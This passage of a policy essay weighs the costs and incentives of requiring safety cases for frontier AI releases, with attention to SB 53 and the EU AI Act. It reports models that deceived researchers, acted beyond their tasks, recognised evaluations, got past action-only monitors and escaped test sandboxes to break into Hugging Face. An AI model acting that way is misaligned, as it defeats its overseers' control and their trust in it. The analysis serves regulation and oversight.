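Suppose the $1 billion model would earn $1.5 billion over a commercial life of six months. If approval takes two of those months, the company loses a third of those earnings, or $500 million. That is 25 times the cost of the safety case and equal to all the profit the company had expected.

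Delay matters less to the $10 million project. If it would earn $15 million over six months, waiting costs $5 million, but the safety case costs $20 million, which the company can't afford. Under these assumptions, delay costs as much as the safety case for a model that would earn $60 million over six months. A large developer should therefore care most about how quickly it can get approval, and a small one about how much evidence it has to buy.

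A flagship model's life may be even shorter than six months. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month, and had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*). At that pace, a two-month delay could hold a model back until its successor was ready. But customers keep using older models, so a model can earn money after it is no longer the newest.

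The calculation also assumes that only this model is late. If a rule delayed every new model by two months, including competitors' models and the company's own next one, each could still have its six months on the market. The company would receive the same earnings two months later, which at a 20% annual cost of capital would cost it about 3% of $1.5 billion, or $45 million, instead of $500 million. A company that delays voluntarily can lose far more than one whose competitors face the same delay.

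Developers can also do some of the work during training, as both Buhl and colleagues and their critics recommend. If only the final tests must wait for the finished model, approval might take weeks instead of months. Frequent updates would make this harder, because if a developer released three versions in three months, each would need at least some new evidence unless the original case already allowed for the changes.

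### A shelved model and a paused training run

OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Gangwar, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks. OpenAI had expected it to improve considerably on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

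This is good evidence that safety testing can stop a release, but weaker evidence about the cost of assurance. OpenAI paid for tests and they found faults, so it did not abandon a safe model because proving its safety was too expensive. In the choice model, this is the risk of spending *K* and still failing to get approval, except that OpenAI set the standard and judged the result itself. The release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November suggests that customers did not wait long for a replacement.

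*OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing, and that in August the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) adds that the company moved resources towards safety. Those resources have a cost even if OpenAI never hires an outside assessor, because the same people and computers could have been improving the model.

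In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said the company's stricter requirements were slowing releases. OpenAI has an interest in appearing careful, and a slower schedule can have several causes, but the cancelled release and paused training run make the statement more credible.

Governments can also delay a release without asking for a safety case. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages and approve access one customer at a time because of security concerns. Developers can plan for a published requirement, so an informal request shortly before launch could be more disruptive, even if it takes little paperwork to meet.

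### When models recognise tests

The formula for failure-free trials assumes that a system behaves the same in testing as in use. That assumption may not hold for a model that can detect tests. AISI's December 2026 report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

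Suppose a developer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that a model misbehaves in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. This normally takes 3,000 trials with no misbehavior. If each is a long task that costs $200 to run and check, the total is $600,000. Now suppose the assessors ignore the 96% of trials in which the model suspects a test. Only one trial in 25 counts, so the developer needs 75,000 trials, at a cost of $15 million.

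That is close to a worst case, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave as it would otherwise, or it may have the same suspicions during ordinary use, in which case the tests would still be representative. But the calculation could also be too optimistic, since a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. More trials of the same kind would then add little, and the developer would have to pay for tests that the model can't distinguish from real work.

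Developers have had a relatively cheap alternative in reading the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. A misbehaving model may reveal its plan there even if its final answer looks harmless. The December report found that this method is becoming less reliable. Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When researchers told models to escape weak simulated sandboxes, recent models were more likely than older ones to get past a monitor that could see only their actions. AISI concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

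Losing the evidence that developers get from reading a model's reasoning would affect more than testing before release. *Loss of Oversight*, an AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that drew on 25 expert interviews, examined how AI systems might become harder to audit before deployment, monitor during use and investigate after an incident. A safety case may need evidence from all three. Without readable reasoning, developers would need more evidence from the model's internal workings or its training, where Buhl and colleagues describe the available methods as immature. AI can reduce the cost of running tests and writing reports, but cheaper tests won't help much if the results are a poor guide to how the model behaves in real use.

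### Whether anyone could make a high-assurance case

A high-assurance case would show that the risk of a catastrophe is very low, with evidence strong enough to persuade a sceptical outsider. Some researchers doubt that any developer could yet make one for a highly capable model. AISI wrote in 2024 that it was not yet possible to build full cases for models significantly more advanced than those of the time, particularly for the risk of losing control of them. Models have advanced a great deal since then, and the December report suggests that some of the evidence has become harder to get.

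The possibility that a model has hidden aims is a large part of what makes a safety case difficult. Suppose a model with hidden aims would cause a catastrophe unless safeguards stopped it, and assessors want the risk of that to be below 0.4%. If they think there is a 1% chance that the model has such aims, the safeguards need to work more than 60% of the time, but at a 20% chance that rises to more than 98%. AISI reports that researchers disagree strongly about how likely severe risks are and how well particular safety methods work. A case that satisfies one qualified reviewer could therefore fall far short for another.

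A safety case also has to address theft. A developer can monitor a model on its own computers, but that offers no protection if a foreign intelligence service steals the model and runs it elsewhere. A convincing case for a very dangerous model would therefore need evidence that the developer can keep out some of the world's best-funded hackers.

Buhl and colleagues accept that adequate safety cases for advanced systems may require research breakthroughs, but they would still keep the requirement. If a developer can't make a reasonable case that a highly dangerous model is safe enough, it should not deploy the model. Under that rule, no amount of money would buy approval until the research succeeded, so the requirement would act as a temporary ban on deployment.

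A company is unlikely to impose such a ban on itself. OpenAI's pause shows that a developer will accept some delay, but waiting years for a breakthrough while competitors kept releasing models could lose the company its place at the frontier.

A more modest reply is that developers should write safety cases before anyone can rely on them. Buhl and colleagues expect early versions to be experimental, with broad objectives instead of precise limits on risk, and advise decision-makers not to depend on them until the methods improve. AISI publishes partial sketches so that other researchers can find the gaps. Such preliminary cases would cost much less than a high-assurance case but provide much less protection.

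Ryan Greenblatt, a critic whom Feakins and colleagues discuss, thinks that asking researchers to argue that a model is safe may distort their judgement. He would prefer them to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues also worry about cases that merely confirm a decision, but reply that making a case properly involves collecting evidence about hazards throughout development. A regulator could reduce the danger by paying a separate team to argue that the model is unsafe, which would add to the cost of outside assessors.

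## How safety-case rules could change which frontier models are used

Suppose a law barred the release of a frontier model until someone outside the company had accepted a safety case for it. A developer could avoid this requirement by using the model only internally, selling it only to a few approved customers if the law exempted them, or training it with less computing power than the law's threshold. Customers could switch to a model whose developer isn't subject to the law. Close equivalents of all these practices already exist, but no law yet requires an accepted safety case, so assurance costs under such a law can't have caused them. They are mainly evidence of how easy each route would be.

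### Using a model without releasing it

Developers have stronger models than the ones they sell. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, includes charts of the company's progress. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, the charts include unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. OpenAI's charts also include an unreleased model.

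The $1 billion model from the earlier cost example would earn $250 million a month from customers for six months. Suppose it also saves its developer $50 million a month in research work. A two-month wait for approval costs $500 million in sales, but the developer can use the model internally during the wait. It would still seek approval, because the remaining four months of sales are worth $1 billion. If it couldn't get approval, it could only use the model internally. A strict rule on release would therefore mostly lengthen the time in which only the developer has its best model, and could do so indefinitely if nobody can show that the model is safe.

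A developer has far fewer staff than customers, but counting users understates the risk of internal use because a model can harm people outside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic and Google have reported similar incidents, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

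*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) requires a large developer's safety framework to address catastrophic risks from using its frontier models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send the state confidential summaries of its assessments of these risks, normally every three months. It doesn't have to publish a report on a model until it makes that model available to others.

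Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state considered the Hugging Face break-in to be below the law's reporting threshold. This may be because most of the critical incidents listed in the law involve death, injury or the results of a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A break-in that only exposed data would usually not qualify as a critical incident.

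Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act applies to such tests. The Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers argue this exemption covers the tests in which the models escaped.

According to a legal memorandum summarised in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, the exemption ends once a company deploys a model, even internally. On that reading, the Act would cover a model a company's engineers use every day, but perhaps not one still in testing. The memorandum also describes some uncertainty about general-purpose models, because the relevant provision mentions placing them on the market but not putting them into service. A company could therefore argue that a model it never sells is outside the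 Act.

The European Commission is acting as if it does have power here. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission's AI Office had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The Commission is now assessing their replies and could open formal investigations in December, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that OpenAI had a duty to report the Hugging Face incident, but that the Act may not require companies to report future incidents.

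Aviation has no comparable gap. An American company that wants to fly an uncertified aircraft only for research still needs an experimental certificate from the FAA, because the aircraft could crash and hurt people on the ground.

### Selling only to approved customers

Anthropic sells one underlying model as two products, Fable and Mythos. According to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

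A safety case covers a system in a stated setting, so Fable and Mythos would need different cases. For Fable, Anthropic would have to argue that the safeguards can withstand anyone who signs up. For Mythos, much of the argument would concern how Anthropic chooses customers and whether those customers can keep other people out.

Suppose 100 million people use a general release, one in a million of them is a capable attacker, and the safeguards stop 99% of attackers. Of the 100 attackers, one succeeds. Now suppose a restricted release reaches 100,000 people and has weaker safeguards that stop only half of attackers. If attackers are equally common among approved users, we would expect only 0.05 successes. But two outsiders with stolen passwords would add one expected success, which would cancel that advantage.

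If a safety case covering only approved customers were much cheaper or quicker, some developers would start there and perhaps never apply for general release. That could be sensible, much like a staged trial of a medical service, but it would leave some legitimate users without the model. A small security firm that was refused access might turn to an open-weight model, whose safeguards anyone can remove.

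Restricting access to a frontier model does not avoid SB 53, because the law treats a model as deployed once even one outside organisation can use it for its own purposes. Access mainly for developing or evaluating the model does not count as deployment. A future law with a broader exemption for approved customers would have to limit their number or the risk they pose. Otherwise, a developer could approve almost everyone.

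The release shows that selling a model with different safeguards to different customers is commercially practical. But Anthropic chose this arrangement itself, so the release isn't evidence of how developers would respond to a safety-case rule.

### Switching to open-weight and foreign models

American companies are already adopting Chinese open-weight models. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes a November report in which the Republican chairs of two House committees cite Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. The chairs attribute the trend to the models' low prices, easy customisation and good performance.

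Assurance costs are not among those reasons. But the report is evidence that many businesses are willing to switch models, even to one from a country their own government distrusts. They might therefore switch away from American models if a safety-case rule made those models worse or more expensive.

Safety-case rules would probably have little effect on prices. If the developer of the $1 billion model passed on the whole cost of a $20 million safety case, it would have to raise prices by only about 1.3% on $1.5 billion of sales. A customer that can already cut its bill substantially by switching would hardly notice the increase. Customers would be more likely to leave if approval kept the best American models off the market for months, or if developers satisfied reviewers by making models refuse legitimate work.

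Open-weight developers would find a safety case particularly hard to make. Once they release a model, they can't monitor how people use it or take it back, and users can train away its safeguards. For a highly capable model, that leaves few arguments besides the claim that it is too weak to cause serious harm. A strict rule could therefore stop American companies from releasing their most capable models with open weights, while foreign companies continued to do so. Penalties would do little to deter them, since a government has few ways to punish a company that does no business in its territory. The technology can remain available even when a sale is blocked, as with comma.ai's free driving software.

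A government could try to restrict the models themselves. In a July 2026 Techdirt post, Masnick reported that the Trump administration had considered limiting open-weight models and that much of the AI industry had opposed the idea in an open letter organised by Nvidia. OpenAI and Google signed the letter days after it came out, but Anthropic had not signed by the time of the post.

### Staying below a computing threshold

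SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer, including some that advanced the frontier.

According to a LessWrong discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic has clarified that its figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there also pointed out that the word "most" does not rule out Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 having used more than 10^26.

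It would be wrong to conclude that Anthropic is exempt. The law's duties depend on the company as well as the model.

| Situation | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|
| Company with over $500m in revenue releases a model above 10^26 | A published framework and a report that summarises its risk assessments |
| The same company uses such a model only internally | The framework and confidential risk summaries |
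| The same company releases a model below 10^26 | No report on that model, and incident reports are voluntary |
| Company with less revenue releases a model above 10^26 | A basic report and incident reports, but no framework |
| Start-up modifies another company's large model | Probably nothing, unless its own computing exceeds the threshold |

If Anthropic has trained even one model above the threshold, it must publish a framework and follow it, but the law only requires the framework to cover the company's frontier models. The law can therefore apply to a large developer but not to several of its strong products.

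There is no sign that Anthropic kept its models small to avoid the law. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had been recommending a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers since June. He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. He also said the Hugging Face incident fell outside the rules because they relied on the 10^26 threshold. The law's definition of an incident suggests a different explanation, though both could be true.

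Developers would have a much stronger incentive to stay below the threshold if crossing it meant a two-month delay costing $500 million instead of just filing a report. They might then spend heavily on more efficient training, or release a slightly weaker model. Regulators would also have trouble checking whether a developer had crossed the threshold, since companies usually keep their computing figures secret.

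A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as training methods improve. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* notes that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today could be trained with 10^25 in about four and a half years. If efficiency doubled every four months, the same reduction would take just over a year.

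Lowering the compute threshold brings more companies under the rules. In October 2026, the investor David Sacks objected to a draft federal bill that would class models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. He said Anthropic had written the bill and, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), argued that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Falling computing costs make that plausible, although a revenue requirement like California's would exempt most start-ups.

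### Where the industry comparisons break down

Developers of small aircraft instruments had to recover a large fixed cost from a few thousand sales. Leading AI developers can spread theirs over far more revenue, so a safety case is less likely to make them give up. Smaller AI companies are more like the instrument developers. When OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, it said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, a technology executive, warned that competitors might be less able to absorb such costs (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). Rogers found the same pattern in medical devices.

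Medical device rules depend heavily on intended use, which is less helpful for a model that can write poetry, diagnose a rash or attack a computer network. If a rule relied on the developer's stated purpose, a company could easily avoid it by selling the model as a general assistant without mentioning any dangerous use. Covering every possible use would require evidence about far more situations than the manufacturer of a heart implant has to consider. Regulators therefore tend to base rules on computing power or tests of dangerous abilities instead, but developers can avoid each of these in a different way.

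The pilot of an experimental aircraft knows it is experimental and has to tell the passengers, but a frontier model can harm people who had no say in its use, such as patients whose hospital loses its records in a cyberattack carried out with the model. The model's customers bear little of that risk, so they have little reason to pay extra for a certificate. Aviation and driving also put bystanders at risk, but a single crash rarely harms people in many countries at once.

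Liability only partly makes up for this. Suppose a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, and a $20 million measure would halve that chance for one year. The measure would prevent $50 million of expected harm. But a developer with $100 billion in assets could not pay for the full harm, and if it also had only an even chance of being sued, it would expect to save just $2.5 million under Shavell's formula. The threat of lawsuits alone would not persuade it to pay for the measure.

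The total-harm calculation also needs to change for models that can help people attack others, because which users switch to another model matters more than how many do. If one user in 100,000 is an attacker, all the attackers could switch without visibly changing the total number of users.

Some lessons from aviation, devices and cars still apply to AI. For example, developers respond to where a legal boundary lies. But the accident rates and market responses in those fields can't be used to predict how many AI users would move or how much harm would follow.

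### What should trigger a safety case

A rule could require an accepted safety case once a model crosses a threshold. The table compares three possible thresholds, assuming that the computing thresholds apply only at release and count only the developer's own training.

| Model | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^25 operations | Dangerous abilities, before release or extensive internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
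| Weak, inefficiently trained, 2 × 10^26 operations | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Strong, efficiently trained, 5 × 10^25 | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Strong, 2 × 10^26, used only internally | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Start-up's modification that removes safeguards, 10^23 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if someone tests it |

Testing for abilities looks best in the table because it measures something closer to the danger. But a developer can't be sure of the result before training, so the cost is hard to plan for. The tests can also miss an ability, especially if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. A developer has little reason to look hard for dangerous abilities if finding them would mean a long delay, so someone else may need to design or run the tests.

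Computing power is easier to estimate in advance. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and to favour definitions that companies can apply early and outsiders can verify. The legislature would have to enact any changes. LawAI's *Scoping and Definitions Comments* (2025) argues that thresholds help keep rules proportionate, but acknowledges that numerical ones are particularly likely to become obsolete.

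OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that labs base limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan objects that this measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. Any proxy for capability creates a similar problem when developers have a lot to gain by staying under the limit.

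A combination would probably work better than any single measure. Suppose a low computing threshold covers 40 models a year, testing each one for dangerous abilities costs $2 million, and five do badly enough that each needs a $20 million safety case. The total is $180 million, compared with $800 million if all 40 needed a safety case. The EU's AI Act already has some of this flexibility. According to inno3's *Open source and AI*, the law presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose a systemic risk, but the Commission can exempt a model above that line or include one below it.

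A safety-case rule that covered internal use would remove the advantage of keeping a strong model in-house. In the earlier example, it would raise the cost of a two-month wait from $500 million to $600 million, because the developer would lose the research savings as well. A model can also do damage during testing, so the rule would need to require some containment and monitoring before the full case was ready. Regulators would have to rely on company records, whistleblowers or assessors inside the company, because an outsider can't easily see what a developer runs on its own computers.

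### Scaling evidence and pricing updates

Aviation regulators ask for less evidence when a failure would do less damage. An AI rule could similarly accept a short, standard safety case for a model with no seriously dangerous abilities, and require attack tests by outside testers and strong evidence about safeguards for a more capable one. This would help smaller developers most. But large jumps in requirements between tiers would give developers a reason to keep their models just below the next tier, so a regulator might do better to add requirements gradually.

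The cost of updates under the rule also needs a separate estimate. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the developer allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and tools, plus extra training that uses 10% as much compute as the original pretraining. It must prepare a new safety case once it uses up either allowance.

Suppose a developer releases monthly updates that each use 3% of the computing used for the original model. The fourth update brings the total to 12%, which triggers a new safety case. If the count restarts after each new case, the developer needs three a year. At $20 million for a full case and $1 million to check each of the other nine updates, the yearly cost is $69 million, compared with $240 million if every update needed a new case.

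The allowance should also depend on what the update changes. A developer could make a model more willing to help with cyberattacks, or remove its safeguards, with much less than 10% of the original computing power. A regulator could let developers approve routine updates under an agreed test plan, as the FDA does for some medical software, but require a new safety case for any change to the safeguards or any sign of a new dangerous ability.

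### Making the certificate worth having

A government can offer developers access to customers in return for certification. The House chairs recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, a rule based on where a model comes from. A government could instead require an accepted safety case for any model used in either setting, including American models.

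Purchasing rules apply to the customer, so they can limit the use of foreign and open-weight models even if the government has no power over their developers. They would not stop a criminal or an ordinary business from downloading such a model. They would also give developers little reason to seek certification if approval took too long. With a two-month delay, certification, including the safety case, would cost the large developer about $520 million, so federal contracts would have to bring in more than that. With a half-month delay, it would cost about $145 million.

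A government could also protect certified developers from some lawsuits. This would make certification more attractive, but could give developers less reason to fix dangers that reviewers missed, as the medical device cases suggest. Compulsory insurance or higher penalties for skipping certification would preserve more of that incentive, although insurers may have trouble pricing a risk with so little history.

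### The case for strict rules

A strict safety-case rule can be worthwhile even if many users switch from the frontier model to an alternative. Switching can't raise total harm if the alternative is no more dangerous than the frontier model was before the rule, which could easily be true of a weaker model.

Attackers' choices support this argument. An attacker who uses a frontier model when they could download an open-weight model without safeguards probably finds the frontier model more useful, even with its safeguards. A rule that drives that attacker to the open-weight model may therefore leave them less capable. It may also give defenders time to fix weaknesses before equally strong uncertified models become available.

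This argument is weaker over a longer period, because foreign developers could use the revenue from customers who leave American developers to catch up sooner. Ordinary users might also face more accidents with a model that nobody has tested well. To judge the rule, a government would need to know how far behind the uncertified models are, how much extra revenue the rule would bring their developers, and how quickly those developers could catch up.

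The severity of the worst risks is another reason for a strict rule. Regulators can learn from car crashes and then order a recall, but they may not get a second chance after an AI-assisted pandemic, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Waiting for better evidence of harm is therefore a poor plan for these risks. The break-ins of 2026 were much less serious, but they happened during tests run by some of the best-funded developers.

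### The case against requiring them now

There is no agreement on what an adequate safety case for a highly capable model would contain, so a law that required such a case immediately would force regulators either to reject almost every strong model or to accept weak arguments. Rejecting almost all of them would effectively be a ban, which a legislature should choose openly. A certificate based on weak arguments could be worse than no certificate, because customers and officials might trust it.

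In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Ziosi et al. warn that regulating too early could entrench ineffective policies, while regulating too late could expose society to serious risks. They present SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later rules. Companies choose and disclose their safety practices, and the state checks their claims. This approach is cheaper than requiring approval before release and should cause less displacement. It also lets the company that profits from a model decide whether to release it.

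The federal government is relying even more on companies' own efforts. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball, October 2026) reported that companies had begun adopting a self-regulatory safety framework that President Trump laid out. Meanwhile, California's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI for more information. Such investigations can raise the expected cost of carelessness, but they usually start after something has gone wrong.

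As a compromise between these positions, a legislature could require large developers to submit a safety case to a regulator before release or extensive internal use, without making them wait for approval. In the earlier example, a company that already tests its models and builds safeguards would pay about $9 million for the case and avoid the $500 million delay. Reviewers could learn what good evidence looks like, and the legislature could later require approval for the kinds of risk reviewers had learned to assess. Until then, the models would still reach users through the uncertified channel, and the regulator would need emergency powers to stop a release if a case revealed an obvious danger.
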